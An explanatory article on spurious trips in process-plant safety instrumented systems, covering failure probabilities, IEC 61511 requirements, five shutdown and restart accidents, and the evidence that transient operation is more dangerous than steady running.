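# Spurious trips and the hazards of shutting down and restarting process plants

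## What a safety trip does and the two ways it can fail

A safety trip automatically stops all or part of an industrial process when a measurement crosses a limit set by the plant's designers. Refineries and chemical plants hold flammable or toxic material at pressures and temperatures where a blocked pipe or a stuck controller can lead to a fire or a gas release. Operators run the plant through an ordinary control system, which keeps levels, flows and temperatures near their targets. A separate safety instrumented system (SIS), made up of sensors, logic and valves or switches, does nothing visible most of the time. It acts when the control system has not kept the process within its limits, and its actions are crude, such as shutting a valve or cutting the fuel to a burner.

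According to Vatn (2022), in the reliability lecture notes *TPK4120*, a safety instrumented system (SIS) must act when a dangerous condition arises and must not interfere with the plant otherwise. It can fail at either task. A spurious trip occurs when the system stops the plant although nothing is wrong. This loses production, and it also creates a safety risk because the plant has to be restarted, and a disproportionate share of serious accidents happen during shutdowns and restarts.

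### From sensor to valve

An example is a vessel that receives liquid hydrocarbon through a feed valve and discharges it through a pipe at the bottom. Ordinary control holds the level at 60% of the vessel's height by adjusting the outflow. If the outlet blocks, the vessel keeps filling until liquid escapes through a vent or another opening intended for gas. To prevent this, the designers add a safety instrumented function (SIF), a single protective action of the SIS, which closes the feed valve when the level is too high.

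In practice the wording has to be more specific than that. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2008), a reprint of international guidance from 2003, gives a model example of a SIF, which closes one numbered valve within 5 seconds when the pressure in one numbered vessel reaches 100 bar. The equivalent here might be to close the feed valve within 5 seconds when the level reaches 90%.

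A level transmitter on the vessel converts the liquid's height into an electric current. The logic solver, usually a programmable controller built for safety work, compares that signal with the trip point of 90%. The final element here is the feed valve and the parts that move it. Compressed air holds the valve open against a strong spring, and a small electrical valve, the solenoid valve, keeps the air in. When the level passes 90%, the logic solver cuts the current to the solenoid valve, the air escapes, and the spring shuts the feed valve. Many functions have several devices at each stage. *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) describes one with three pressure transmitters, a single logic solver and two shutdown valves on the same pipeline.

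All of this has to finish in time. Suppose the outlet blocks with the level at 60%, and the level then climbs by 2 percentage points a minute. The vessel overflows after 20 minutes. The International Electrotechnical Commission's *Functional safety* (2016), known to engineers as IEC 61511, calls that interval the "process safety time". The level reaches the trip point after 15 minutes, which leaves 5 minutes for the transmitter, the logic solver and the valve to respond. A valve that closes in 5 seconds is easily fast enough here, but it might be too slow for a fast chemical reaction.

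The rising level behind a blocked outlet is a demand, a real dangerous condition that calls for a trip. The trip should bring the process to a safe state. IEC defines this loosely as the "state of the process when safety is achieved", but requires the designers of each SIF to specify a state in which the process is stable and the SIF has averted the hazardous event or sufficiently limited its effects. In the vessel's safe state, the feed valve is shut and the level no longer rises. Other processes may have to pass through several intermediate states to reach a safe state, and some safe states last only while the process is still being controlled. For example, a reactor may still give off heat and need cooling after its feed has stopped.

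The SIF also needs to be largely independent of ordinary control, because otherwise a single fault could both create a demand and disable the protection against it. For example, if a transmitter shared by the level controller and the SIF stuck at 60%, the controller would let the vessel fill while the logic solver kept receiving a normal reading.

### Why a lost signal stops the plant

In the example, the logic solver trips the feed by cutting the current. Engineers call this arrangement de-energise to trip, and it is the usual one in process plants. Gamma Electronics' *Measurement and Control* describes the same practice, with solenoid valves that are energised in normal running and air-operated trip valves that move to their safe position if the air supply fails.

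The reason is that with de-energise to trip, a cut cable or blown fuse closes the feed valve at once, so the vessel cannot overfill and technicians know that they have a fault to find. In the opposite design, energise to trip, the logic solver has to send current to the solenoid valve to close the feed. Without extra monitoring, the same fault goes unnoticed, and the plant runs with a failed SIF until the next test or demand.

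With de-energise to trip, the plant keeps running only while everything between the power supply and the spring works. A corroded terminal, a burnt-out solenoid coil or a leak in the air line shuts the feed valve just as a real high level would. GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems*, an extract from a textbook, gives the example of an energised relay that pops open. Designers who choose de-energise to trip exchange hidden faults for unnecessary stops, usually with good reason, but the stops result from that choice and would occur even with well-made equipment.

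The principle does not apply automatically to sensors. Industrial transmitters commonly send 4 milliamps for an empty vessel and 20 for a full one, so a broken wire, which gives zero, produces a signal below the empty reading. That signal would not trigger a high-level trip by itself. The designers have to choose how the logic solver responds to such a reading, and IEC includes this choice, along with the response to frozen signals and open circuits, among the matters to consider when specifying the SIS program. If they choose a trip, every broken wire causes a spurious trip, but if they choose an alarm, the plant runs without working protection against overfilling until somebody repairs the wire or stops the feed by hand.

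Some functions energise to trip. Designers may prefer this where a spurious trip would itself do serious damage, as when a deluge system drenches equipment. IEC lets designers choose and requires the specification to cover the choice for each SIF.

### Dangerous failures and "safe" ones

IEC defines a failure as dangerous if it "impedes or disables a given safety action", and as safe if it favours that action. For the level function, a feed valve rusted open is a dangerous failure and a burnt-out solenoid coil is a safe one. If the SIF has only one transmitter, one logic solver and one valve, any safe failure sets off the trip regardless of the level.

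According to GlobalSpec, many engineers dislike the word "safe" here because there is nothing safe about a nuisance trip. A failure is defined as safe or dangerous only with regard to a given function. Suppose the vessel's feed valve is also the outlet valve of another vessel upstream. When the solenoid coil burns out and the valve closes, the downstream vessel cannot overfill, but the upstream vessel loses its outlet and begins to fill. If the upstream vessel has its own SIF that depends on draining liquid through that valve, the burnt-out coil disables that SIF, so the same failure is safe for the downstream vessel's function and dangerous for the upstream vessel's.

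Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, describe a very similar case from the oil and gas industry. A production separator splits the output of a well into oil, gas and water, and the false closure of a valve on its outlet may itself create a hazardous event. They give this example alongside that of an airbag that goes off while the car is moving.

IEC 61508, the general standard for safety systems across all industries, defines a safe failure as one that triggers the safety function, or makes it more likely to trigger, thereby putting the equipment into a safe state or keeping it there. This definition implies that the stop does no harm. IEC 61511, the process-industry standard, adds that a state that is safe for one function may make a hazardous event more likely for another, and that the limit on spurious trips of the first function can take this added risk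 into account. It also requires designers to identify process states that are safe individually but hazardous when they occur together. Its example is several units releasing gas to the same flare at once, which a single power loss could cause.

### Putting numbers on the two failures

The probability of failure on demand (PFD) measures dangerous failure. It is the average chance that a SIF does not work when a demand comes. The name is slightly misleading because, as Vatn points out, the figure does not depend on whether a demand occurs. It is the chance that the SIF is out of action at a given moment, averaged over time.

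For a SIF without spare parts the calculation is short. Let λ be the rate of dangerous failures that nobody notices, and τ the interval between the tests that would reveal them. Just after a test the SIF is in working order. At a time t after the test, the chance that it has failed is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very close to λt as long as λt is small. The chance therefore climbs in a nearly straight line from zero to λτ, drops back to zero at the next test, and has an average of

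PFD ≈ λτ / 2.

Suppose the level function has one hidden dangerous failure in 100 years and technicians test it every year. Its PFD is 0.01 × 1 / 2 = 0.005, so it misses one demand in 200. If they test it every four years, the PFD rises to about 0.02, or one missed demand in 50. If the outlet blocks once every ten years, the vessel would overflow about once in 2,000 years with yearly tests and about once in 500 years with tests every four years.

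The spurious trip rate (STR) is the expected number of spurious trips of a SIF per year. It is the sum of the contributions from the sensors, the logic solver and the final elements. Besides trips caused by faulty devices, Lundteigen and Rausand count those caused by false demands, such as a flame detector reacting to reflected sunlight or a welder's torch, and by dangerous failures that the system's self-tests detect, if the plant is designed to trip on them. An STR of 0.1 means one spurious trip every ten years on average, so a plant with 50 such functions can expect five a year.

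Designers state the reliability they need from a SIF as a safety integrity level (SIL), a band of required reliability from 1 to 4. IEC sets these bands for low-demand operation, where demands come no more than once a year:

| SIL | PFD | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to below 0.1 | more than 10, up to 100 times |
| 2 | 0.001 to below 0.01 | more than 100, up to 1,000 times |
| 3 | 0.0001 to below 0.001 | more than 1,000, up to 10,000 times |
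| 4 | 0.00001 to below 0.0001 | more than 10,000, up to 100,000 times |

The risk reduction is 1 divided by the PFD. With yearly tests, the level function makes overflows 200 times less frequent, which puts it in the band for SIL 2. With tests every four years, it drops to SIL 1. To qualify for a SIL, a function must also meet IEC requirements on spare channels and on preventing errors in design and software. When a hazard seems to require SIL 4, designers have to reconsider the process itself, for instance whether it could hold a smaller quantity of hazardous material, because such a low PFD is very hard to achieve and to maintain for the life of a plant.

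The table does not cover spurious trips. A function that trips the plant needlessly once a month can have the same SIL 3 rating as one that does so once in fifty years.

### What IEC 61511 requires

IEC 61511 is the process-industry version of IEC 61508. Manufacturers of transmitters, logic solvers and valves follow IEC 61508, while the companies that combine these devices into an SIS or operate it follow IEC 61511. The amended text, IEC's *Functional safety* (2017), covers industries including chemicals, oil and gas, paper, pharmaceuticals, food and non-nuclear power generation.

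Someone has to write a safety requirements specification before the SIS is designed. Clause 10.3.2 lists its contents, which include the safe state, the assumed demand rate, the response time, the SIL of each SIF and the "maximum allowable spurious trip rate for each SIF". A limit on spurious trips is therefore compulsory, but the clause gives no figure, so whoever writes the specification must choose one. Lundteigen and Rausand note that the standard also does not explain how the rate should influence the choice of design. Neither standard has a formula for calculating the rate. According to Ye, safety engineers often ignore the requirement altogether. They focus on the PFD, which determines the SIL, and spurious trips come from failures labelled "safe".

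This clause is in the first part of IEC 61511. The current edition of that part is still the second, published in February 2016 and amended in August 2017. IEC (2026) included it in the complete set of the standard issued on 13 February 2026. The amendment did not remove the requirement, which Ye quotes from the 2017 text. A revision may follow, because IEC (2016) gave this edition a stability date of 2026, when the responsible committee decides whether to reconfirm, amend, replace or withdraw it.

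IEC 61508 is closer to changing. The 2010 edition is still current, but Genorma's catalogue entry *IEC 61508-1 ED3* shows that voting on the third edition of Part 1 closed on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* lists publication for early 2027. A new edition could change the general definition of a safe failure, but it would not remove the duty to set a maximum spurious trip rate, which comes from IEC 61511.

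Designers can lower the PFD by adding equipment, but this tends to cause more spurious trips. If the vessel has a second feed valve in line with the first, either valve can stop the flow when the other sticks open, so a missed trip is less likely. Either valve can also close by mistake, so the rate of spurious trips from the valves roughly doubles.

A plant set to trip more readily will also trip more often without cause, and people have to restart it each time. Designers therefore have to decide how much protection against missed trips is worth having when it leads to more shutdowns and restarts, which are themselves dangerous.

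## Working out what a stop and a restart do to the plant

A trip can close a feed valve in seconds, but the equipment around it may stay hot, pressurised and full of material for days. The trip's designer has to work out what each part of the plant will do once flow, heating or cooling stops, and what people will have to do to restart the plant.

Five accidents show how this can go wrong. They began in different ways.

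| Accident | What stopped the plant | What happened later | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anacortes, Washington, 1998 | Unplanned: a storm cut power and steam | Workers opened a drum that was still hot inside | 6 |
| Grangemouth, Scotland, 2000 | Unplanned: a damaged cable cut the power | A steam main burst, and a unit caught fire during its restart | 0 |
| Augusta, Georgia, 2001 | Unplanned: operators abandoned a startup after about an hour | Workers opened a tank that was under pressure | 3 |
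| Pascagoula, Mississippi, 2002 | Deliberate: the company idled a column after a fault upstream, then left it idle through a planned turnaround | Leaking steam heated the contents until they exploded | 0 |
| Ras Laffan, Qatar, 2026 | Deliberate: urgent maintenance, according to the energy minister | The plant exploded two days into its restart | 13 |

None of the official investigations of the first four accidents traced a stop to a spurious trip. A power failure that affects only the logic solver causes a spurious trip, because it stops a healthy plant. When a whole site loses power, the cooling pumps and boilers stop too, so the danger is real and the SIS should act. After a spurious trip, operators usually still have cooling water, steam and working instruments. The stops at Anacortes and Grangemouth therefore happened under worse conditions than most spurious trips would create, although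 the physical mechanisms are the same.

### Heat that stays and material that changes

The contents of a vessel warm up when more heat arrives than leaves. In normal running, the flow through the vessel carries away much of the heat. A stop ends that flow, but heat can still come from hot metal, a leaking steam valve or the material's own reactions.

At Pascagoula, steam got through closed valves and heated a distillation column. According to the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), an independent federal agency, First Chemical Corporation stopped feeding the 44-metre column on 7 September 2002. About 4,500 litres of mononitrotoluene, an ingredient of dyes and rubber chemicals that can decompose explosively, stayed inside. Steam kept heating the column through open valves until 22 September, when operators shut them because of a fire elsewhere on the site. Demand for the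 product was low, so the company left the column idle until after a turnaround of the whole plant.

The valves leaked steam. In later tests one let through more than 80 kg an hour, enough, by a rough calculation, to warm the liquid by about 20°C an hour if no heat escaped. In the five days after operators closed the valves, the bottom of the column never cooled below about 150°C. It cooled to near ambient temperature only after 29 September, when the plant shut down its boilers for maintenance. The boilers came back on 5 October, and by mid-morning the liquid had reached about 213°C. Wet steam at the plant's supply pressure condenses at around 217°C, so the decomposition itself probably supplied the heat for the further rise to more than 232°C by 13 October. The column had eight temperature indicators without alarms, and CSB found no evidence that anyone was monitoring them. The explosion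 injured three people and threw a six-ton piece of the column to within about 15 metres of a crude oil tank.

The CSB's tests implied that the liquid could stand for about 35 days at 213°C before it began to heat itself noticeably, but for only a little over one day at 234°C. A column like this stays safe only for a limited time, which shortens quickly as the column warms.

CSB's *Management of Change* describes an incident at the Equilon refinery in Anacortes involving a delayed coker, a unit that turns tar-like oil into lighter fuels and a coal-like solid called coke. In normal operation, hot oil fills a tall drum. Operators then inject steam, which opens passages through the tar, followed by water, which flows through the passages and cools the mass. On 24 November 1998 a storm cut the power, leaving hot oil in a drum that had been filling for an hour and was about 7% full. Electricity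 came back after 2 hours, but the steam supply took another 10 hours to return. By then the oil in the feed pipe had started to solidify, and operators could not get steam into the drum by the normal route.

Staff had no written procedure for a partly filled drum. In 1996, after a similar interruption, they had cooled one with water, and a torrent of water, oil and coke poured out when they opened it. An internal team recommended writing a procedure, but nobody finished it. Because of the 1996 incident, the supervisor in 1998 ruled out water and left the drum to cool overnight. The next morning the bottom flange felt cool, and sensors on the drum's outer surface read about 110°C, compared with about 430°C for a typical full drum. Only the material next to the wall had cooled. The cooling time of a solid mass grows with the square of its thickness, and CSB estimated that the drum needed weeks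 to cool. About 37 hours after the power failure, workers opened it, and hot oil vapour escaped and caught fire, killing six people. The decision to open the drum had not been urgent, and a heat-loss calculation would have revealed the danger.

An aborted startup can leave a vessel in much the same condition. At the BP Amoco plastics plant in Augusta, operators sent the first output of each startup to a waste vessel called the catch tank. They originally did this for 30 minutes, and later extended it to 50 without reviewing the effect on safety. On 12 March 2001 the extruder, the machine that finishes the plastic, failed to run, and operators abandoned the startup after about an hour. CSB found that staff had skipped the extruder check on the startup checklist that day.

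The catch tank now held far more hot plastic than usual. The plastic kept reacting and then decomposed, giving off gas that made it foam up into the vent pipes, where it hardened. In the tank, a crust 8 to 13 cm thick formed around a molten core. The pressure gauge was on the blocked vent piping, so workers could not rely on its reading. About twelve hours after the startup attempt, three workers had removed half of the 44 bolts on the tank's cover when the pressure blew the cover off and killed them.

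### What the rest of the site loses

Units on a large site share boilers, cooling water, electricity and a flare, the tall burner that disposes of gas a unit cannot keep. A unit that trips may send its gas to the flare, stop taking material from the unit upstream and stop supplying the one downstream. Designers size the flare for a certain combined release, and several units tripping together can exceed it.

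A power failure on 29 May 2000 shut down half of BP's Grangemouth complex at once. According to the *Major Incident Investigation Report BP Grangemouth* (2003), by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, workers digging a trench had damaged an underground cable, which later failed. The nearest circuit breaker should have disconnected the cable and left the rest of the network running, but two small pieces of plastic, possibly left over from an old test, had disabled the breaker's relay. Breakers further up the network cleared the fault instead, which blacked out the north side of the site.

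The refinery and the chemical plants there shut down in an emergency, with smoky flaring. The south side kept running at first, but it depended on the north for cooling water and for naphtha, the feed for its ethylene plant. The flare also needed steam, which is commonly used to mix air into the flame for cleaner burning. As these supplies failed, operators had to carry out a controlled shutdown of the ethylene plant and an oil and gas processing plant. Nobody was hurt. In 1992–93 HSE had studied 100 chemical companies and found that they saw power losses mainly as a matter of quality, production and profit.

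### Pressure surges and repeated heating

Stopping a moving liquid quickly raises its pressure. When a valve shuts, the liquid next to it halts while the rest keeps coming, and a pressure wave travels back along the pipe at roughly the speed of sound in the liquid. For a fast closure the rise in pressure is

Δp = ρcΔv,

where ρ is the liquid's density, c the speed of the wave and Δv the speed that the liquid loses. Take a hydrocarbon with a density of 750 kg per cubic metre and a wave speed of 1,000 metres per second, flowing at 2 metres per second. The rise is 1.5 million pascals, or 15 bar, on top of the pressure already in the pipe.

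A closure is fast in this sense if it finishes before the wave has travelled to the far end of the pipe and back. The feed valve in the overfilling example closes in 5 seconds, so it would cause the full surge on a feed pipe longer than 2.5 km. On a shorter pipe, the returning wave relieves some of the pressure. The designers could also slow the valve down. The trip comes 5 minutes before the vessel overflows, so a valve that took 30 seconds to close would still be quick enough.

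Steam pipes can suffer a surge without any valve closing, as probably happened at Grangemouth on 7 June. After the power failure, extra water went into the drains while the drainage pumps had no electricity, and it flooded a tunnel that carried steam pipes under a public road. To inspect the tunnel safely, staff closed a steam trap, a device that lets condensed water out of a pipe, and nobody reopened it. Water then built up in the pipe and enclosed a bubble of steam. The bubble collapsed, and the resulting surge burst a main 46 cm in diameter. HSE could not establish the exact sequence but considers this the most likely mechanism.

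Changes in temperature also strain the equipment. Steel expands by about 12 millionths of its length per degree Celsius, so a 50-metre pipe that cools by 300°C becomes about 18 cm shorter. Bends and sliding supports can absorb the movement. Where they do not, each stop and restart stresses the metal, and the repeated stress may eventually crack it.

Operators at Grangemouth had attempted 19 startups of the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products, in the 11 weeks before the fire on 10 June. The power failure had shut the unit down, and during the restart a branch pipe at the foot of a distillation column broke. The leaking hydrocarbon caught fire within minutes. The original builders had probably fitted the wrong kind of joint in the 1950s, and the later removal of a valve had left the pipe without proper support. HSE's laboratory found fatigue cracks, probably caused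 by vibration, but could not tell whether they had grown slowly in normal running or quickly during startups and shutdowns. The power failure made this restart necessary, but the pipe was already weak, and the earlier startups had other causes.

### Bringing the plant back

During a shutdown, air can enter equipment that normally holds only fuel, and unburnt fuel can collect where there is air. In a furnace, for example, if a burner goes out while gas keeps flowing, or a fuel valve leaks during the stop, the firebox can fill with a mixture of fuel and air that explodes when someone lights the burner. Operators therefore blow air through the firebox before relighting the burner, and close the fuel valve again if no flame appears within seconds.

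The Grangemouth cracker had an accident of this type in November 1999. Operators injected torch oil, a fuel that should burn inside the vessel, to heat the unit during a long startup. The vessel was too cool to ignite the oil, but they injected a considerable amount more without anyone confirming that it was burning. HSE believes that hot spots in the catalyst vaporised the oil, and the vapour ignited in the ductwork of a boiler. BP had considered an automatic block on torch oil at low temperatures but decided that written procedures were enough.

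Instruments suited to normal running can mislead operators during a stop or restart. A transmitter that infers the level in a vessel from the pressure at the bottom is calibrated for a certain liquid density, so it gives a wrong reading if the liquid is colder than usual. The pressure gauge on the Pascagoula column measured only vacuum, so when operators let in nitrogen to end the vacuum before maintenance, they could not confirm that they had let in enough. According to CSB, air probably entered afterwards, and air can speed up the decomposition of mononitrotoluene.

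Restarts also involve much more manual work. At the Grangemouth cracker, operators had to open a drain several times to remove water from a hot column before sending liquid on to a second column, which ran at a lower temperature and pressure. Any water carried over would have flashed into steam in the second column and might have damaged it.

Such work puts people close to the equipment. Four or five people were near the Grangemouth leak and escaped unhurt. In 1992, part of a heat exchanger burst at the Sodegaura refinery in Japan during the startup after a turnaround, according to the Loss Prevention Bulletin, a process-safety journal. Workers heard gas hissing and went closer to look, and the explosion killed ten of them.

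CCPS's *Startup Hazards* (2005), a notice from the industry-sponsored Center for Chemical Process Safety, adds several everyday problems. Manual valves may be in the wrong position after a shutdown, as the steam trap was at Grangemouth. Instructions may be inexact, and staff at a continuous plant may have little experience of the steps because they seldom start it. They may also be tired from long hours during the shutdown and under pressure to resume production. The notice does not estimate how much each problem contributes. More practice is only a partial answer, since the Grangemouth operators had plenty of recent practice.

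The most recent of the five accidents, at the Barzan gas plant in Ras Laffan on 21 June 2026, also happened during a restart. The National's *Qatar gas plant blast leaves 54 injured and 18 missing* (2026) gave the first count early on 22 June. Later that day Saad al-Kaabi, Qatar's energy minister, announced 13 dead and 66 injured. MEED's *QatarEnergy confirms 13 deaths in gas plant explosion* (2026) gave the same figures on 23 June.

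Early reports gave conflicting reasons for the plant's shutdown. gCaptain's *Thirteen Dead, Dozens Injured, After Blast During Restart at Giant Qatar LNG* (2026), a Reuters story, opens by saying that workers were restarting operations halted after an Iranian attack in March. It later quotes al-Kaabi as saying that production had been deliberately stopped in December 2025 for urgent maintenance and had restarted only two days before the explosion. Alagos (2026), in *Qatar mourns 13 lives lost in Ras Laffan blast*, reports that the minister also distinguished Barzan from the units damaged in March, which are in another part of the complex and liquefy gas for export. Al-Kaabi's account is more specific and probably gives the right reason.

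Al-Kaabi ruled out sabotage but did not give a technical cause. He also said there was "no loss of containment", which to engineers means that no material escaped from its equipment. That is hard to reconcile with an explosion and fire at a gas plant, unless he meant that nothing was still escaping. Going by his statements, Barzan was an accident during a restart after a deliberate stop, but we cannot yet use it as an example of any particular mechanism.

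### Choosing a state the plant can stay in

To identify the safe state for a SIF, an engineer can go through the plant section by section and work out what would happen after each possible stop. This includes where the heat would go and what the contents would turn into after an hour, a day or a month, as well as which valves must stay tight and which supplies must keep running. The engineer also has to consider how people will restart the section, because restarting may be dangerous even from a state that was easy to reach.

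Whether a shutdown is safe often depends on how long it lasts. Shutting off the steam and leaving the liquid in the Pascagoula column might have been acceptable for a short repair, if the valves had been tight and someone had watched the temperature. In a digest of accidents during startups and shutdowns, CSB advises plants to continue monitoring equipment that is on standby and to specify when operators should empty it. It also warns against relying on a single closed valve. Two closed valves with an open drain between them are safer, because the drain carries away whatever leaks past the first. Operators can also disconnect the pipe or bolt a solid plate across it.

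For some processes, a partial stop is safer than a full one. A reactor that still gives off heat after its feed has stopped needs its cooling pump and stirrer to keep running. A distillation column can often run for a while with all its product returning to it. A furnace may be able to drop to a low flame, which avoids a large temperature change and a relight.

A partial stop has to remove the danger that made the trip necessary. In the overfilling example, the feed valve must close, but pumps and heaters elsewhere in the unit may not need to stop. If there is enough time, a staged reduction can also come before the trip. Suppose the outlet is blocked, the level is rising by 2 percentage points a minute, and an alarm sounds at 70%. The trip at 90% is then 10 minutes away. If the control system halves the feed, the level rises by 1 point a minute and the operators have 20 minutes to clear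 the outlet. The trip remains in place in case they fail. A reaction that can run away in ten seconds leaves no time for a staged reduction, so the SIF has to act at once.

Holding a unit on standby also carries risks. The Loss Prevention Bulletin describes a 1987 explosion at another Grangemouth unit, a hydrocracker, which treats heavy oil with hydrogen at high pressure. While the unit was on standby, a high-pressure vessel lost the liquid that had kept gas from leaving through the outlet. The gas blew through into a low-pressure vessel, which exploded, killing one person.

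A unit on hold therefore still needs level control and working trips, and it may also need cooling, steam and power throughout the hold. If the plant cannot guarantee these utilities, the designers need a state that does not depend on them, usually cold, depressurised and empty. They also need a procedure for reaching that state from any point in the operation. At Anacortes, such a procedure would have had to cover a drum that was 7% full when the steam failed.

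## Weighing the evidence that stopping and starting are dangerous

The accidents at Anacortes, Augusta and Ras Laffan show that stopping or restarting a plant can end in deaths, but plants also catch fire while running steadily. To judge how much a spurious trip matters for safety, a designer needs to compare the rate of serious accidents per hour of starting or stopping with the rate per hour of ordinary running.

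The comparison needs only two shares. Let s be the share of accidents that happen in transient operation, and t the share of time that plants spend in it. With N accidents in T hours, the accident rate is sN/(tT) in transient operation and (1 − s)N/((1 − t)T) at other times. N and T cancel, which leaves

rate ratio = (s/t) / ((1 − s)/(1 − t)).

If half of all accidents happen during transient operation, which takes up a tenth of the time, the ratio of accident rates is (0.5/0.1)/(0.5/0.9) = 9, so an hour of transient operation is nine times as dangerous as any other hour. The ratio is above 1 whenever transient operation's share of accidents, s, is larger than its share of the time, t.

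Analysts can estimate s by sorting accident reports, but estimating t requires records of how long plants spend starting up, shutting down and recovering from upsets. When asked about refinery shutdown statistics in Chemical Processing's *What Is the Best Way to Manage Transient Operations* (2024), Trish Kerin, director of the Safety Centre at Britain's Institution of Chemical Engineers, was "not aware of anybody logging any general statistics" on shutdowns or startups. Yet several well-known figures seem to rely on such statistics.

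### "Five times" and "ten times"

A common claim is that process safety incidents, meaning fires, explosions and chemical releases, occur five times more often during startup than during normal operation. It appears in a footnote in CSB's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) and again in CSB's 2018 digest of startup and shutdown accidents. Both cite page 113 of a 1995 book by CCPS, which cites the insurance broker Marsh McLennan's 1992 list of large property losses.

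Marsh still publishes this list. The 1992 version was the 14th edition, and Marsh's *The 100 Largest Losses 1972-2001* (2003) was the 20th. A list of expensive accidents does not show how long plants spend starting up, so it cannot give a rate by itself. CCPS may have combined it with an estimate of t, though CSB does not mention one. Alternatively, "five times" may mean that there were five accidents at startup for every one in normal running. That would put 83% of those accidents at startup, far more than in any later count.

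CSB also attributes to the book the statement that most incidents happen during startup, although startup takes up only a small part of a plant's life. This conflicts with the statement that the incident rate during startup is five times the normal one. At that rate, a plant would have to spend one sixth of its time, or two months of every year, starting up for startups to produce even half of all incidents. If startups took 2% of the time, they would produce only about 9% of incidents. At least one of the two statements must be wrong, or mean something different from what it seems to.

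The "ten times" figure comes from "Incident Rates for Amoco Process Units", a memo by the oil company's director of refining process safety. According to CSB, Amoco analysed 15 years of its own operations and concluded in 1996 that incidents were ten times more likely during startups than during normal operation. A company can look up its own operating hours, so this may be the only popular figure based on a measured t. But CSB does not report how many incidents Amoco counted, how serious they were or how it calculated the rates. CSB cited the memo to show that the refinery's owners had known startups were dangerous, and the conclusion was enough for that purpose. The memo is weaker support for a general rule about process plants, because it covers one company and the data are at least thirty years old.

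### Half the incidents in a tenth of the time

The figure engineers quote most often today has a similar history. Scott Ostrowski and Kelly Keim, two process safety engineers at ExxonMobil, wrote in 2010 that a typical refinery or petrochemical plant spends less than 10% of its time in transient operations, but that more than 50% of its process safety incidents happen during them. Their article in Chemical Processing, *Tame Your Transient Operations*, describes a way of reviewing operating procedures for hazards and is not a study of accidents. CSB calls it "a 2010 study of incidents in the refining industry", and Occupational Health & Safety's *CSB Releases Safety Digest on Startups and Shutdowns* (2018) repeated that description.

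Ostrowski and Keim cite only one source for both numbers, a three-part article from 1998 by I. M. Duguid, a consultant who collected reports of past incidents in the oil, chemical and petrochemical industries. The 50% could come from a collection of incident reports, but it is hard to see how the 10% could.

Duguid later enlarged the database to 1,000 incidents, and *Analysis of Past Incidents in the Process Industries* (Duguid, 2008) reports that 45% of them happened when the plant was not in normal operation. The share was fairly stable, at 37% for incidents before 1970, 50% in the 1970s, 47% in the 1980s, 42% in the 1990s and 47% from 2000 to 2005, though the earliest and latest periods had far fewer incidents. Duguid still recommends telling operators that "over half" of all incidents occur during shutdown, startup, maintenance and abnormal operations. If t is 10%, a share of 45% lowers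 the rate ratio from 9 to about 7.

Duguid's 45% is a poor match for the 10% of time because it includes maintenance, which Ostrowski and Keim do not list as such among their transient operations. Their definition is otherwise very broad. Besides startups and shutdowns, it includes unusual feedstocks, running with a major pump out of service, runaway reactions and "a loss-of-containment event". But an escape of material is usually the accident itself, so nearly every accident would count as transient operation, even the bursting of a corroded pipe while the plant was running steadily. Duguid cannot have counted in that way, since more than half of the incidents in the database fall under normal operation.

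The popular figures also probably draw on some of the same accidents. Duguid's references include the 11th, 16th and 20th editions of Marsh's list, and "five times" goes back to the 14th. The rough agreement between the figures is therefore less reassuring than agreement between two separate collections would be.

### One hundred large losses

The best-documented count comes from *An Analysis of Common Causes of Major Losses* (Jarvis and Goddard, 2017), by two risk engineers from London insurers. It covers fires and explosions at onshore oil, gas and petrochemical sites between 1996 and 2015 that each caused losses of more than US$50 million, counting both damage and lost business. Jarvis and Goddard found the losses in a broker's database and excluded natural disasters and any case whose cause they could not establish well enough. That left 100 losses, 51 of them at refineries.

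For each loss, they judged what the plant had been doing. "Normal" meant steady conditions within the usual limits. "Maintenance" meant that a specific job, typically one needing a work permit, had directly contributed to the loss. "Non-routine or infrequent" covered planned but uncommon operations such as startups, and "abnormal or unplanned" covered upsets and emergency responses. They call the last two groups "transient".

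They also separated mechanical integrity failures, such as corroded pipes, bad welds and leaking joints, from all other losses. They give the operating modes as percentages of each group, which convert into these numbers of losses:

| Operating mode | Mechanical integrity failures | Other losses | All losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 31 | 5 | 36 |
| Maintenance | 1 | 16 | 17 |
| Non-routine or infrequent | 8 | 22 | 30 |
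| Abnormal or unplanned | 3 | 14 | 17 |
| Total | 43 | 57 | 100 |

Transient operation therefore accounts for 47 of the 100 losses, close to Duguid's share even though Duguid included maintenance. If plants spend 10% of their time in transient operation, the loss rate during that time is 8 times the rate during the rest.

Readers of Clarke's *The Hazards of Transient Operations* (2022) could easily calculate a lower share by mistake. The paper introduces a review of 140 losses between 1996 and 2021, but its percentages come from the 2016 version of the 100-loss analysis. Clarke writes that 57% of losses were "operations-related" and that 63% of these happened in transient operation. Multiplying the two gives 36% of all losses and a rate ratio of about 5, but this leaves out 11 mechanical failures that also happened in transient operation, 8 of them during startups, which bring the share to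 47%. The term "operations-related" adds to the confusion, because Lloyd's Market Association's *Onshore energy report calls for improved risk surveys to reduce major losses* (2016) labels the same 57% "non-mechanical integrity failure". Clarke also writes that transient operations account for "the vast percentage of losses", which overstates a share of 47%.

Jarvis and Goddard break the 47 transient losses down further:

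| What was happening | Losses |
|---|---|
| Startup | 19 |
| Switching between pieces of equipment | 9 |
| Planned shutdown | 0 |
| Other infrequent operations | 2 |
| Power failure | 4 |
| Equipment trip | 2 |
| Steam failure | 1 |
| Cooling water failure | 1 |
| Blockage | 4 |
| Operation beyond safe limits | 2 |
| Other abnormal situations | 3 |

Only 27 of these losses involved a startup, a trip or the failure of a utility. The other 20 came from events such as switching pumps or a blocked pipe, with no sign that the plant had stopped. Some, particularly the blockages and operation beyond safe limits, look like the dangerous conditions that trips are meant to catch. These losses are not a reason to trip less often, and a better SIS might have prevented some of them.

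The absence of planned shutdowns suggests that starting is more dangerous than stopping in an orderly way, but the classification may exaggerate the difference. Jarvis and Goddard counted preparing equipment for maintenance as part of maintenance, so the 17 maintenance losses could include fires that broke out while operators were emptying a unit for a turnaround.

There is also some doubt about whether startups cause all the accidents that happen during them. In the eight mechanical failures during startup, changing conditions exposed weaknesses that nobody had noticed in steady running. Some of those pipes and joints would probably have failed later anyway, so the startup may mainly have made those accidents happen sooner.

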